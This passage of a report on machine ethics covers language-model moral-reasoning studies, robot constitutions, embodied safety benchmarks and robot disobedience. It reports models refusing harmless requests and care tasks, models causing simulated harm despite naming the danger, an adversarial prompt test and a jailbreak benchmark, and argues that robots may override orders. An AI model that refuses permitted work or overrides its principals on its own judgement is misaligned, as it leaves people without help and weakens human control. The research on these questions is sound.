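| Classic push, avoid personal harm first | 0.508 | 0.520 | 0.889 | 0.520 | 0.764 |
| Push, switch or self-sacrifice, avoid personal harm first | 0.955 | 0.192 | 0.996 | 0.625 | 0.849 |

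Subtracting the cost worked best in every reported world. The agent that learned only from the task reward did worse than chance at the classic lever, probably because it headed straight for its goal, while the random agent sometimes pulled the lever by accident. In the last row, acting at random scored 0.955, so some of the high scores are not impressive.

The results show that standard methods for safe reinforcement learning can fail to follow a ranking of moral norms even when given one. The experiments didn't test whether a machine can learn the ranking from people, because the designers wrote the norms and the simulator reported every violation. Rosen and colleagues acknowledge that a strict ranking can't represent a tragic choice between norms of equal force.

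### Advice from general-purpose models

Few researchers would now build a separate model like Delphi, because general-purpose language models can discuss almost any moral problem. In his 2026 essay *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, the philosopher Seth Lazar says he thought technical machine ethics was mostly a waste of time until models that could follow instructions changed his mind. These models learn a good deal about morality by predicting the next word in text from much of the internet. Developers then shape their behaviour with further training, including feedback from people.

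Language models learn from people's moral judgements but do not simply copy them. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, put 22 realistic dilemmas to several models and to a representative sample of 285 Americans. The models were more altruistic than people in dilemmas that set self-interest against the common good. They also showed a stronger omission bias, which is a preference for doing nothing over acting, in dilemmas that set the best overall result against a moral rule.

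A second study, with 490 people, confirmed the omission bias and also found a bias towards answering "no", whatever the question, in every model except GPT-4o. Suppose one care assistant asks whether to report a colleague's mistake, and another asks whether to keep quiet about the same mistake. If the answer to the first is "no", the answer to the second should be "yes", but a model with this bias may answer "no" to both. Cheung and colleagues found no such tendency in people. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, both biases persisted in the models when the researchers used more natural dilemmas.

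This design can expose inconsistency without anyone needing to know the right answer, because the physical action stays the same while the wording changes. Omission bias is harder to interpret, because a comparison with a sample of Americans can't show whether a model that prefers inaction more than most people do is wrong or rightly cautious. The models tested are now out of date, so the study is evidence of what can go wrong, not a measurement of models in late 2026.

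*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compares advice from GPT-4o with advice from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes "The Ethicist" column in the *New York Times*. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated the advice on 50 dilemmas. They considered GPT-4o's advice slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct, and saw no significant difference in nuance.

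Those ratings measure how advice comes across to readers, which matters for a robot that has to explain itself. They can't show that the advice was better, since nobody followed it and saw what happened. Fluent prose may also have raised the ratings. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* makes that argument about an earlier study, in which people compared GPT-4's moral explanations with those of undergraduates. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, quoted by Scientific American, thought such results should be treated with skepticism, given how difficult the column's questions are.

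### Good verdicts and good reasons

In February 2026, Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and eight colleagues from Google DeepMind and several universities published *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* in *Nature*. They distinguish moral performance, which means producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which means producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. A model could perform well without being competent, much as a student who has memorised the answers to last year's exam can get full marks without understanding the subject. Their definition of competence is narrower than Malle and Scheutz's, which also covers skills such as apologising.

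The distinction matters when a danger takes an unfamiliar form. A model that advises against a scalding bath because it has read many similar warnings may then go wrong, while one that responds to the risk of injury is more likely to get the new case right. Joshua May, a co-author, told the University of Alabama at Birmingham's news site, UAB Reporter (2026), "You can perform well but not understand." He doesn't think current systems have moral competence, but he thinks future ones might.

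The first obstacle to testing for competence is that a model may only be imitating moral reasoning, which Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem. Its training data probably includes the standard dilemmas and the commentary on them, so testers need cases that are not in that data. One of the roadmap's examples involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother.

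Testers also need to repeat each case in different forms, because trivial details can change a model's answers. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" changed the answers. They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral preferences could not be upheld.

Another difficulty is that many considerations affect a moral decision at once. The roadmap proposes testing models by changing one consideration at a time, including some that are irrelevant. For example, a competent model should accept lying to a spouse if the lie protects a surprise party, but its answer should not change because it is Tuesday. The roadmap also recommends tests that allow for moral differences between cultures.

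Such tests can rule out some forms of imitation, but they can't directly show why a model answered as it did. A model might respond to the right features in every case tested and still be using a shortcut that fails elsewhere. The same is true of people, although we have much longer experience of how people behave in unfamiliar situations.

### Results from 2026

Several studies have since tried to test more than models' verdicts. Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, asked whether models can pick out the morally relevant features of a case despite distractions. They tested eight models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, on 1,000 short cases each, first without distractions and then with irrelevant details, an emotional story or an unrelated conversation added.

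The researchers turned each list of features into numbers that represent its meaning, and measured how similar the lists were. Lists for unrelated cases scored between 0.57 and 0.69, depending on the model. Lists for the same case, made with and without distractions, scored between 0.80 and 0.86. The number of features often changed, but their content stayed much the same. A far smaller model scored much lower, sometimes no higher than unrelated cases did, so the measure can detect failure.

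This test needs no human judges or agreed answers. But a model would also look stable if it gave the same vague list for every version of a case. Kilov and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, and add that reasoning about written cases doesn't guarantee good conduct.

*Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) was less encouraging. It found that the same kind of emotional stories shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases. The two findings are compatible because the other study compared the features that models listed, not their judgements. A model might list the same features each time but weigh them differently after a sad story.

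Researchers disagree about how *MoReBench* (2025) scores reasoning. Philosophers wrote detailed marking criteria for its 1,000 dilemmas, and an automated judge checked how many criteria a model's analysis met. The best models met only about 60% to 75%. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue that comparing the models' answers with these criteria was unfair, because the philosophers were listing everything that might matter, while the models were writing an ordinary answer. They gave the models the philosophers' task, using 100 of the dilemmas.

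| Model | Share of philosophers' points in the model's own criteria | Share in its ordinary analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (small) | 86.2% | 53.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B (small) | 81.2% | 54.4% |

They also found that 44% of the human criteria broke *MoReBench*'s own rule on generality. Rewriting those criteria raised models' scores by an average of 18.4 points.

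Zhu and Lazar conclude that models are much better at moral reasoning than researchers had thought. The table supports part of this, since frontier models clearly know most of the considerations that philosophers raise. But the small Llama 3.1 beat Gemini 2.5 Pro at writing criteria and was far behind it at producing an analysis. Listing considerations therefore seems to test knowledge more than judgement, but a care robot has to decide which consideration matters most.

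Lazar's group has also tested whether models' values are coherent. They wrote 100 "ladders", each with seven versions of a statement that made an outcome steadily better or worse, and compared every version with 30 unrelated statements, 20 times each. If a model prefers saving ten people to saving five, it should also choose saving ten over any other outcome more often than it chooses saving five. The best models scored between 70% and 80% for coherence, and a model without the usual later training scored 10%. Lazar had expected higher scores, and suspects that models become less coherent on subjects far from their training.

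### When a rule deserves an exception

The queue-jumping research showed how readily people set a rule aside when its purpose does not apply. Pattison, Manuali and Lazar tested for something similar in AI models in a 2026 study, *Blind Refusal*, which Lazar describes in his essay. They collected realistic requests for help in getting round rules that were unjust, absurd or illegitimate, or that deserved an exception. Helping with these requests would harm nobody. Other requests, which a model would be right to refuse, served as controls.

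OpenAI's GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate in both groups. Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, helped with many requests it should have refused. Claude and Gemini distinguished between the two groups better, though they also refused some harmless requests. Lazar thinks the cause is the way companies train their models to obey rules, not an inability to tell a bad rule from a good one.

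The control cases make this a better test than counting refusals, since a model can't do well by always helping or always refusing. The result still depends on the researchers' view of which rules deserve respect, and some readers would sort the cases differently. The test also concerns advice to a person who wants to break a rule. A robot that breaks a rule itself takes on more responsibility, so perhaps it should refuse more often.

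### Judging the hot bath

Delphi could judge "running a very hot bath for an elderly woman who asked for one", and might judge it differently if the description added that she can't feel heat in her feet. But the person writing that description would first have to notice the nerve damage and see that it matters, which is most of the moral judgement required. Like a consequence engine, Delphi also evaluates only the actions it is given, so it would not suggest a cooler bath.

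A current language model given the whole story, including the care notes, would probably list her nerve damage, her wishes, the temperature limit and the absent nurse. It could also suggest the cooler bath. It is less clear whether it would weigh these facts sensibly. An omission bias might lead it to refuse any bath, which would leave her cold and ignore her wishes. If it tended to obey every rule, it might also refuse a cleaner who needs water above 44 °C to scrub an empty tub.

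A tester could follow the roadmap and change one fact at a time. If the resident has normal feeling in her feet, the case for letting her decide becomes stronger. The model's advice should not change if she asks on a Tuesday instead of a Monday, or wears a blue dressing gown. The tester could also ask both whether the robot should run the bath and whether it should refuse to. Passing would show that the model's advice depends on the feeling in her feet, her wishes and the temperature, and not on the wording of the question.

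## Do good judgements in words become good actions in a robot?

For a robot to act on a language model's advice, the advice has to become a plan and the plan has to become movements, and either step can go wrong. In *Look Before You Jump In*, Chang, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, whether closing a microwave would be risky while a cat sat in the path of the door, and it said yes. They then put the same model in control of a simulated robot arm and told it to close the microwave. It planned to keep clear of the cat, but still hit it with the door.

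### From a request to a movement

Many of the newest robots combine two AI models with a layer of conventional safety engineering. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics family is a well-documented example.

An embodied reasoning model watches the scene, plans the task and directs the model that moves the body. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) calls ER 2 a "high-level brain". It takes in video and speech, talks to people and can search the web. Developers give it a list of tools, such as a navigation program or the model that moves the arms. ER 2 calls these tools one step at a time and uses the video to check whether each step has worked.

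A vision-language-action model then produces the movements. In the 2025 version of the system, the planner gave this model an instruction in ordinary language for each step (Google DeepMind, 2025).

Below both models, conventional controllers limit force and prevent collisions. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On Device Model Card* recommends connecting an action model to these controllers as well as to a reasoning model. Rules about distance and speed are usually numerical. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026), a safety benchmark for humanoids directed by language models, has one rule that cuts the robot's top speed to 30% when a person is less than a metre away and another that stops the robot if its camera disconnects. Its rules follow an international standard for industrial robots. The benchmark includes them in the language model's prompt, so the model could fail to obey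 them.

Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares the company's safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, but a hazard has to pass through every slice to cause an accident.

A moral judgement enters this system mainly through the planner, which receives the request, the view of the room and any written rules in its prompt. The judgement can then get lost at several points. The planner may focus on the task and overlook the hazard. Its instruction for the next step, such as "turn on the tap", may leave out the reason for being careful. The action model will probably follow the instruction anyway, because it learned by imitating demonstrations, and Chang and colleagues point out that nothing in such training teaches a model to decline a command it can carry out. The controllers can't make up for this either, because a robot can set a bottle of pills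 beside a toddler without exceeding any limit on force or speed.

Avoiding that kind of harm is called semantic safety, because the danger depends on what things mean in context. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) give the examples of serving peanuts to someone with a nut allergy and putting a soft toy on a hot stove. They thought there were too many rules against such actions to list in full, and tried to have AI models write as many as possible.

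### Rules made from pictures

A robot constitution is a list of behaviour rules in ordinary language that developers put in the prompt of the model controlling a robot. An earlier Google DeepMind system, AutoRT, had one inspired by Asimov's laws. OODA Loop describes it as a set of "safety-focused prompts" with instructions not to choose tasks involving humans or animals. People wrote these rules by hand, so the rules covered only the dangers the writers had thought of.

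Sermanet and colleagues, who also work at Google DeepMind, generated rules from pictures of hazards. They made these pictures by editing harmless ones, because staging real hazards would have been dangerous.

1. They took a random frame from videos of everyday tasks in homes and offices.
2. A model that understands images suggested a change that would make the scene risky, such as adding a small child next to the robot or a chainsaw to the table. An image generator then made the change.
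3. The first model invented several contexts for the new picture, with good, neutral and bad instructions for each. Picking up the chainsaw might suit a demolition robot but not a robot butler clearing the table.
4. The model also wrote rules that would prevent the bad actions. One was "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being".
5. To build a constitution, a program went through the rules and added each one only if it was new and did not conflict with those already chosen.

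The researchers then had a language model amend some of the constitutions. The model invented a case in which a rule would give the wrong result, added wording to deal with that case, and repeated the process. For example, Asimov's First Law could stop a robot from performing life-saving surgery, because a surgeon has to injure the patient. An amendment requiring the robot to minimise harm would let it operate.

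Amending rules this way automates the patching that Scheutz warned about, in which each fix exposes another gap. It also makes the rules very long. After ten rounds, one constitution of 128 rules grew from 12,520 characters to almost 298,000, about the length of a short novel. Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge that a constitution this long is hard for people to check and slows the model down.

### The ASIMOV benchmark

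The researchers used the same process to produce questions for testing models, and published the questions as the ASIMOV benchmark. Some questions use the edited pictures. For others, a language model rewrote reports from about 100 American hospital emergency departments as scenes that involve a choice. In one scene, a school custodian has just mopped the hallway before the students change classes, and could put up "wet floor" signs or leave without doing so. A third group contains dilemmas, many based on science fiction.

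A model reads each situation and proposed instruction, and answers whether the instruction is undesirable or, if the model has a constitution, whether the instruction breaks its rules. The alignment rate is the share of answers that match human judgements. The researchers also ran an adversarial version, where they told the model to treat good as bad but still follow its constitution strictly. A model with sound values can fill the gaps in a vague constitution, so this version tests how much guidance comes from the rules themselves.

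These are some of the results for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

| Rules in the prompt | Normal | Adversarial | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Hippocratic Oath | 85.6% | 58.1% | 71.9% |
| Asimov's three laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Nine rules written by Anthropic | 86.4% | 69.8% | 78.1% |
| 32 generated rules | 79.1% | 58.4% | 68.7% |
| The same 32 rules, amended five times | 86.7% | 74.6% | 80.6% |
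| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The best average, 84.3%, was well above the average for any human-written set. Amendment raised the 32 generated rules from 68.7% to 80.6%, though before amendment they did worse than Asimov's laws. But ten rounds of amendment lowered the average for Asimov's laws from 75.1% to 67.7%.

Much of the advantage of long constitutions comes from the tests with an adversarial prompt, which make up half of the average. Without that prompt, the best constitution in the table beat having no rules by only 4.1 percentage points, and a two-line constitution, amended once, that told the model to think like a good person scored slightly higher, at 88.8%. A long constitution is therefore most useful as protection against a model whose own values have gone wrong, and adds little accuracy on these questions when the model's values are sound.

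The benchmark is also much smaller than it looks, because only 1,140 items have human labels. A model wrote the rest of the roughly 514,000 situations as training material. On the hospital questions, six generated rules raised Gemini's score from 89.7% to 94.7%, but that is only about eight more correct answers on 163 labelled items.

Sermanet and colleagues also tried a constitution on live video. The model refused to approve cutting a banana because its constitution protected fragile items. It had identified the banana and the knife correctly but missed the purpose of the rule, as in the case of the ambulance and the park sign. No list of rules can entirely prevent this kind of mistake, and the researchers conclude that a constitution has to work together with common sense. A constitution can make a model's moral common sense more consistent and easier to inspect, but it can't create that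 common sense.

### Moving pictures and heavy boxes

In the first ASIMOV benchmark, models could often answer questions about pictures without using them, because the wording revealed the danger. A robot has to detect danger in a moving scene and account for what its own body can do. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) tests both abilities with a second version, ASIMOV-2.0. It has 319 written scenarios, 287 short videos and 164 pictures, each paired with a physical limit. Human raters supplied the correct answers.

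The leading models of September 2025 (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1) picked the most likely of four possible injuries from a written scene 92.3% of the time on average. They were worse at predicting the effect of an action, and the best model was right 74% of the time about whether a proposed action would remove, reduce, increase or not affect the risk.

Recognising risks was harder on video than in text. The gap was 27% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% for GPT-5, but smaller for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The videos did not show exactly the same scenes as the text, so the gap may partly reflect harder cases. Timing was also difficult, and an answer that is one second late would not help a child reaching towards an electrical outlet. When asked for the last moment at which a robot could have prevented an injury, Gemini 2.5 Pro came within half a second of the human answer in 56% of the videos.

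In the tests of physical limits, each model received a description of a robot's body. For example, one robot could lift 10 kg with one arm and 20 kg with two, and the model had to point to the objects it could safely pick up. Models broke the stated limit in 38.6% to 75% of cases. In another test, the model had to choose where a robot with a simple clamp could grip a pictured object without the object rotating out of its grasp, and all three leading models chose an unsafe place. The models failed because they could not reliably connect a written description of a gripper with the shape and weight of an object in a picture, not because they had any moral objection to the limits.

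Training seems to work well against this kind of failure. Jindal and colleagues trained a Gemini robotics model on just 200 further examples, teaching it to list every object and check each one against the limit before answering. It then broke the limits less often than any other model they tested.

### Gemini Robotics 2 and its planner

Google DeepMind released its next generation of robot models on 30 July 2026. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) reports that the new action model can control a humanoid's whole body, while earlier versions controlled only the upper half. The planner, Gemini Robotics ER 2, can direct tasks that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions. As the action model improves, a bad decision by the planner can cause harm in more ways.

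The release included a benchmark called ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests the planner as a supervisor. It measures whether the planner refuses to call the action model for something unsafe, can predict that a task is impossible, and asks a person for help when uncertain. These abilities are closer to what a care robot needs than answering questions about pictures. In *Gemini Robotics 2*, an independent review of the release, Utomo (2026) points out that the launch announcement gave no scores for ASIMOV-Agentic and left them to a separate safety report.

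Google DeepMind did publish scores for two simpler abilities, which Utomo reproduces.

| Model | Followed safety instructions | Detected people within a metre |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 (April 2026) | 47.2% | 51.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 83.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.9% | 77.1% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | 97.9% | 93.0% |

The improvement in four months is large, and Hansen and Xu add that ER 2 stopped a humanoid when a person came near and restarted it once the area was clear. But the company was testing its own model, and the tests cover cases where somebody has already stated the limit or decided that the robot should stop. A planner could score 97.9% on following safety instructions and still fail to detect a danger that no instruction mentions.

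Even a good plan can fail when the robot carries it out. In Google DeepMind's tests, the planner ER 2 scored 74.0% when a person controlled the robot remotely on its instructions, 60.0% with a real action model and 42.9% with a simulated one. A person can work out what a vague instruction means and recover from a clumsy grasp, which probably explains much of the difference.

Google DeepMind is more cautious in its terms of use than in its announcements. Its information sheet for one model, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), forbids users to rely on the model for safety-critical work, such as healthcare. The company also says that its feature for stopping near people is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". On 10 November 2026 it released an updated action model, which Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) presents as an advance in dexterity, reliability and safety. People can also manipulate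 models of this kind into unsafe acts. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) reports that the company released a test of their resistance, ASIMOV-Jailbreak, on the same day as the updated model.

### Knowing about a danger and acting on it

The microwave and the cat come from a benchmark that Chang and colleagues built to compare models' answers about a danger with their actions. It has 91 hazardous household scenes, based on safety standards and home-insurance surveys, and 12 safe ones that call for similar movements. In a hazardous scene, a robot might be told to put a tissue box on a lit stove or a bottle of medicine within a baby's reach. None of the hazardous tasks can be done safely, so the robot should always refuse them.

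The researchers tested 12 general-purpose models, which used camera images to choose simple movements such as picking, placing and turning. A simulator recorded whether the harmful situation occurred. In a separate test, each model saw the same scene and instruction but only had to answer whether carrying out the instruction would be a safety risk. This selection shows how far the results of the two tests can differ.

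| Model | Called the task risky when asked | Refused when in control | Failed at the task | Caused harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.9% | 72.2% | 4.0% | 23.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 72.2% | 1.8% | 26.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.0% | 56.8% | 4.0% | 39.2% |
| Grok 4.7 | 92.7% | 24.9% | 28.2% | 46.9% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 95.6% | 12.8% | 23.8% | 63.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 92.7% | 3.3% | 93.8% | 2.9% |

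GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper and faster model than Astra, recognised more of the dangers than any other model in this table but also caused the most harm. Qwen3-VL-235B did little harm, but only because it could rarely complete a task. Across all 12 models, harm was most common when the instruction sounded innocent and the danger was visible only in the picture. It occurred in 49.7% of those runs, compared with 25.2% when the harm was obvious from the words alone, as in an order to put a knife on a baby.

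The gap between words and actions is real, but the table may exaggerate it. Chang and colleagues asked about risk only for hazardous scenes, so a model that called everything risky would have scored 100%. The question also drew the model's attention to safety, which the prompt for controlling the robot did not mention. Chang and colleagues also set the models' reasoning effort to low, and Jindal and colleagues had found that more reasoning generally reduced violations of physical limits.

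The researchers had to tell the models that the home was real, because otherwise the models often called the baby a doll before acting on it. A simulated baby is not a real one, so a model that harms it may not be showing bad judgement. But tests on physical robots suggest that simulation does not fully explain the harmful actions. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports on RoboHarm, a benchmark in which three models controlled real robot arms and received five kinds of hazardous request. The models explicitly refused in 22 of 300 trials, and 20 of those refusals came from one model on one task.

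Chang and colleagues also tested eight vision-language-action models without a planner. These models cannot refuse in words, so staying still counted as a refusal. Only one model ever stayed still, in 4.4% of hazardous runs. The models caused fairly little harm because they could not do most of the tasks. When the researchers trained one of them, π0.5, on safe versions of the tasks, it became more capable and its harm rate rose from 19.0% to 34.6%. A robot that is safe only because it lacks skill will become more dangerous as it improves, unless the planner or another safeguard improves too.

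### Too careful on paper

Refusal is the right response to every hazardous task in that benchmark, but most dangers in a care home need a different one. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes six responses. The bathroom examples below are invented.

| Response | When it is right | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | The task is already safe | A cleaner wants very hot water in an empty tub, and nobody else is near |
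| Refuse | The goal itself is harmful | A visitor tells the robot to scald a resident |
| Clarify | The robot lacks information it needs | A resident wants her bath "like yesterday's", and the robot has no record of it |
| Constrain | The task is acceptable with safeguards | The robot fills the tub to 43 °C and checks the temperature before the resident gets in |
| Recover | Something has gone wrong and the robot can fix it | The water reaches 47 °C before anyone gets in, so the robot adds cold water and measures again |
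| Escalate | The situation needs a person | A resident has slipped in the tub and can't get up |

Their benchmark has 1,632 tasks set in AI-generated scenes, some with a single picture and others with a sequence. To get full credit, a model has to choose the right response, identify the risk and propose a workable way of handling it. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, getting full credit on 56.1% of single-picture tasks and 61.5% of sequences. On single pictures, it chose the right response in 72.6% of cases and also identified the risk in 69.6%. The larger drop, to 56.1%, came when it also had to propose a way of handling the risk. GPT-6 Astra had similar trouble. In sequences that called for safeguards, its handling was inadequate in 27.1% of the cases where it had chosen the right response and understood the risk.

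The leading models erred towards caution. Claude Opus 5.5 went ahead without a necessary safeguard in only 4.6% of the single-picture tasks that needed one, but it refused, questioned or restricted 49.2% of the tasks that were already safe. It also handed a person 22.2% of the problems that a robot could have fixed by itself. A care robot that ran baths this way would rarely burn anyone, but it would call nurses so often that it would save them little work.

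Training can make this worse. Cui and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on 40,000 safety examples. Its overall score on sequences rose from 13.1% to 27.4%, but the share of fixable problems it handed to a person rose from 7.1% to 55.6%.

These results seem to contradict those of Chang and colleagues, whose models were too ready to act, probably because the tasks differed. Cui and colleagues asked for a written decision and listed the possible responses, which reminded the models that they could refuse or ask, whereas the models in the other benchmark had to carry out a task. Neither result supports making models more or less cautious in general, because the same planner could hesitate over a harmless request and then overlook a real danger while carrying out the next.

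*LEASH* (2026) found that models were more cautious around people in physical scenes than in simulation. Its tests included moving a cleaver around someone's hand and passing a small knife to a person. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon never completed either task safely. Handing over a knife is an ordinary part of cooking, so a kitchen robot that can't do it safely is of limited use, whether it refuses or does it badly.

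### Sight, knowledge or judgement?

To find out why models caused harm, Chang and colleagues sorted the 1,224 runs that ended in harm according to the short comments the models wrote after choosing each set of actions.

Perception errors were the least common, at 8.7%. In these runs the model mentioned the hazard but misdescribed it, for instance by saying a lit stove was off. The share would probably be higher in a real home, because every hazard in the benchmark was visible from the start.

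In 48.7% of the runs, the model never mentioned the person or thing at risk, or never mentioned the hazard as a hazard. In another 26.2%, it mentioned them but showed no sign of recognising a danger. One model planned to put an object down "just left of the baby", mentioning the baby only to mark a position. Most of these models could recognise such dangers when asked, so they usually had the relevant knowledge but failed to use it, much as a carer in a rush might serve a resident the wrong pudding despite knowing her allergies.

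Noticing a moral question is part of moral common sense, so these failures matter for machine ethics even though the models would have condemned the result. But the comments are imperfect evidence, because the models wrote them after choosing the actions and may have registered something without mentioning it.

In the remaining 16.3% of runs, the model identified a danger and went ahead anyway. Some of these cases are mistakes about cause and effect, although this group looks most like bad moral judgement. Claude Fable 5.2 put medicine next to a baby while "staying clear of the baby". It accounted for the risk of bumping into the baby but not the risk of the baby swallowing the medicine. Poisoning was the hardest category for the models in general. They refused only 6.7% of those tasks, perhaps because putting down a closed bottle looks harmless.

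Prompting models to write out some reasoning before acting made almost no difference, but reminding them that the people and animals in the pictures were living beings reduced the share of runs with harm from 37.4% to 30.4%. The reminder contained no information about stoves or medicine, so the improvement suggests some of the harm came from what the models paid attention to.

All these tests mainly cover injury, damage, and unclear or openly harmful requests. Chang and colleagues' six hazard categories do not include invasion of privacy, humiliation, lying or discrimination. Benchmarks that rely on simulators will tend to leave such wrongs out, because a simulator can easily detect a cat in the path of a door but has no comparable way to detect an insult.

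### Running the hot bath

Suppose the resident with nerve damage in her feet asks the care robot for a very hot bath. The robot has a planner like ER 2, an action model and a constitution. Google DeepMind's terms would prohibit using ER 2 for this, but the example shows what each part of the system would have to do.

The planner must first connect "diabetes" in her care notes with the danger of hot water. If asked whether a very hot bath was risky for her, a leading model would very probably answer yes. But the robot receives only an ordinary request, like the instruction to close the microwave, and has to check her notes without being prompted.

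A constitution could prompt the robot to look. One of the generated sets of rules requires the robot to put people's safety and well-being above completing its goals, and to seek guidance in unfamiliar situations. These rules are sensible but don't specify how much weight to give her wishes. "Never fill the tub above 44 °C" is clearer, but automatic amendment could only add exceptions one at a time, with no guarantee that the list was complete.

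If the planner chooses 43 °C and a heated room, it has to break the task into steps for the action model. An instruction to turn on the hot tap contains nothing about the resident's feet, so the planner has to keep monitoring the temperature. ER 2 can read liquid thermometers and digital displays, but it scored 65.7% on reading instruments in general, according to Utomo. A thermometer wired directly to the robot's software would avoid that weakness.

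The conventional safety layer would do little about the heat, because a tap can pour scalding water without the robot moving fast or pressing hard. It might even prevent the robot from helping, because a robot that stops whenever someone comes close couldn't offer the resident an arm as she climbs out, when she is most likely to fall.

A thermostatic valve that kept the tap below 44 °C would protect the resident's feet from scalding, whatever the models output. But it would also stop the cleaner from getting hotter water, and the robot would still have to explain to the resident why her bath was cooler than she had asked for.

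## When should a robot refuse an order?

Robot models in 2026 carry out some dangerous orders and refuse some harmless ones, so they need good grounds for refusing. A guide dog has such grounds when its owner tells it to cross the road and it sees an oncoming car that the owner doesn't know about. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (2026) uses the term "intelligent disobedience" for cases like this, in which an assistant deliberately overrides an instruction to prevent harm.

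### Five checks before obeying

Scheutz has worked on this problem with Gordon Briggs, then a colleague at Tufts University's Human-Robot Interaction Laboratory. Their paper *Sorry, I Can't Do That* (Briggs and Scheutz, 2015) lists five questions that a robot should answer before it accepts an order.

1. Knowledge: does it know how to do this?
2. Capacity: is it physically able to?
3. Priority and timing: can it do this right now?
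4. Social role: does its role oblige it to do this for the speaker?
5. Permissibility: would the action break a norm?

Few people would object to a robot that refuses an order because it has a broken arm. The last two checks are more controversial, and Briggs, Williams and colleagues defend them in *Why and How Robots Should Say ‘No’* with examples of robots that obey when they shouldn't. One robot follows a stranger who calls to it in the street. Another, asked by a contractor for one more floor plank, rips a board off the neighbour's fence. A third leaves the common area of a care home, where it is on duty, because a resident says she needs help in her room. They count this as a mistake because the request falls outside the robot's current duties. That judgment seems hasty, since the resident might have dropped her glasses or might have chest pains, and a good carer would ask what was wrong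 before deciding whether to leave the common area.

Briggs and Scheutz wrote the last two checks as a rule in deontic logic, with O for "obligatory" and P for "permitted":

O(a) ∧ ¬P(¬a) → adopt a as a goal

The two conditions are equivalent in standard deontic logic, but they are separate here because the robot works them out from different facts. The obligation depends on who gives the order. A supervisor can give ordinary orders, but only an administrator can give certain reserved ones. The permission depends on the action's effects. The robot may leave an action undone if doing it might harm anyone, including the robot itself.

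The software uses a different sequence from the list. It first checks whether the speaker is giving it an order, then whether it knows how to carry the order out, and then whether the rule above requires it to. It then tries the action, and discovers physical obstacles only at this stage.

### A robot at an edge

Briggs and Scheutz demonstrated the checks on a Nao robot standing near the edge of a surface. The robot sat down and stood up when asked. Then a person told it to walk forward. It knew how to walk, the person had authority, and it did not yet believe there was any danger, so it started the walking program. The program switched on the sonar, found nothing ahead to stand on, and stopped. The robot apologised and explained why.

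When the person repeated the order, the robot refused at an earlier stage. It now believed that support was missing and could infer from its rules that walking might harm it, so it objected that walking was unsafe. The person promised to catch it. The robot said okay, and it walked when given the order again.

The promise worked because the safety rule allows exceptions. But the published rules don't test whether the person can or will keep the promise, so a careless or malicious speaker could make one too. This matters little if the robot is risking only itself, but a promise should not be enough if the robot is carrying a resident. The demonstration was a proof of concept with hand-written rules about a few dangers, and it didn't test whether the robot could recognise a danger that nobody had described.

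### When an obedient robot does worse

A robot might also disobey because it has worked out that the person wants something other than what she ordered. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies this case mathematically.

A person gives a robot one order after another. Each action a has features φ₁(a), φ₂(a) and so on, such as how hot a drink is, and a weight θ for each feature says how much she cares about it. The value of the action to her is

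R(a) = θ₁φ₁(a) + θ₂φ₂(a) + …

She knows the weights, and the robot has to infer them from her orders. She tends to order what is best for her but sometimes slips. The probability that she orders a is proportional to exp(R(a)/β), so if β is close to zero she almost never makes a mistake, and if β is very large she orders at random. The benefit of letting the robot use its own judgement is the "autonomy advantage":

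Δ = average of [R(what the robot does) − R(what she ordered)]

When a robot obeys an order, it does exactly as well as a robot that always obeys, so it can do better only by sometimes disobeying. Milli and colleagues proved that a robot that infers what a person wants as well as possible from her orders never does worse, on average, than one that always obeys. It does better unless she is perfectly rational. The less reliable her orders are, the more the robot eventually gains, although it also takes longer to learn what she wants.

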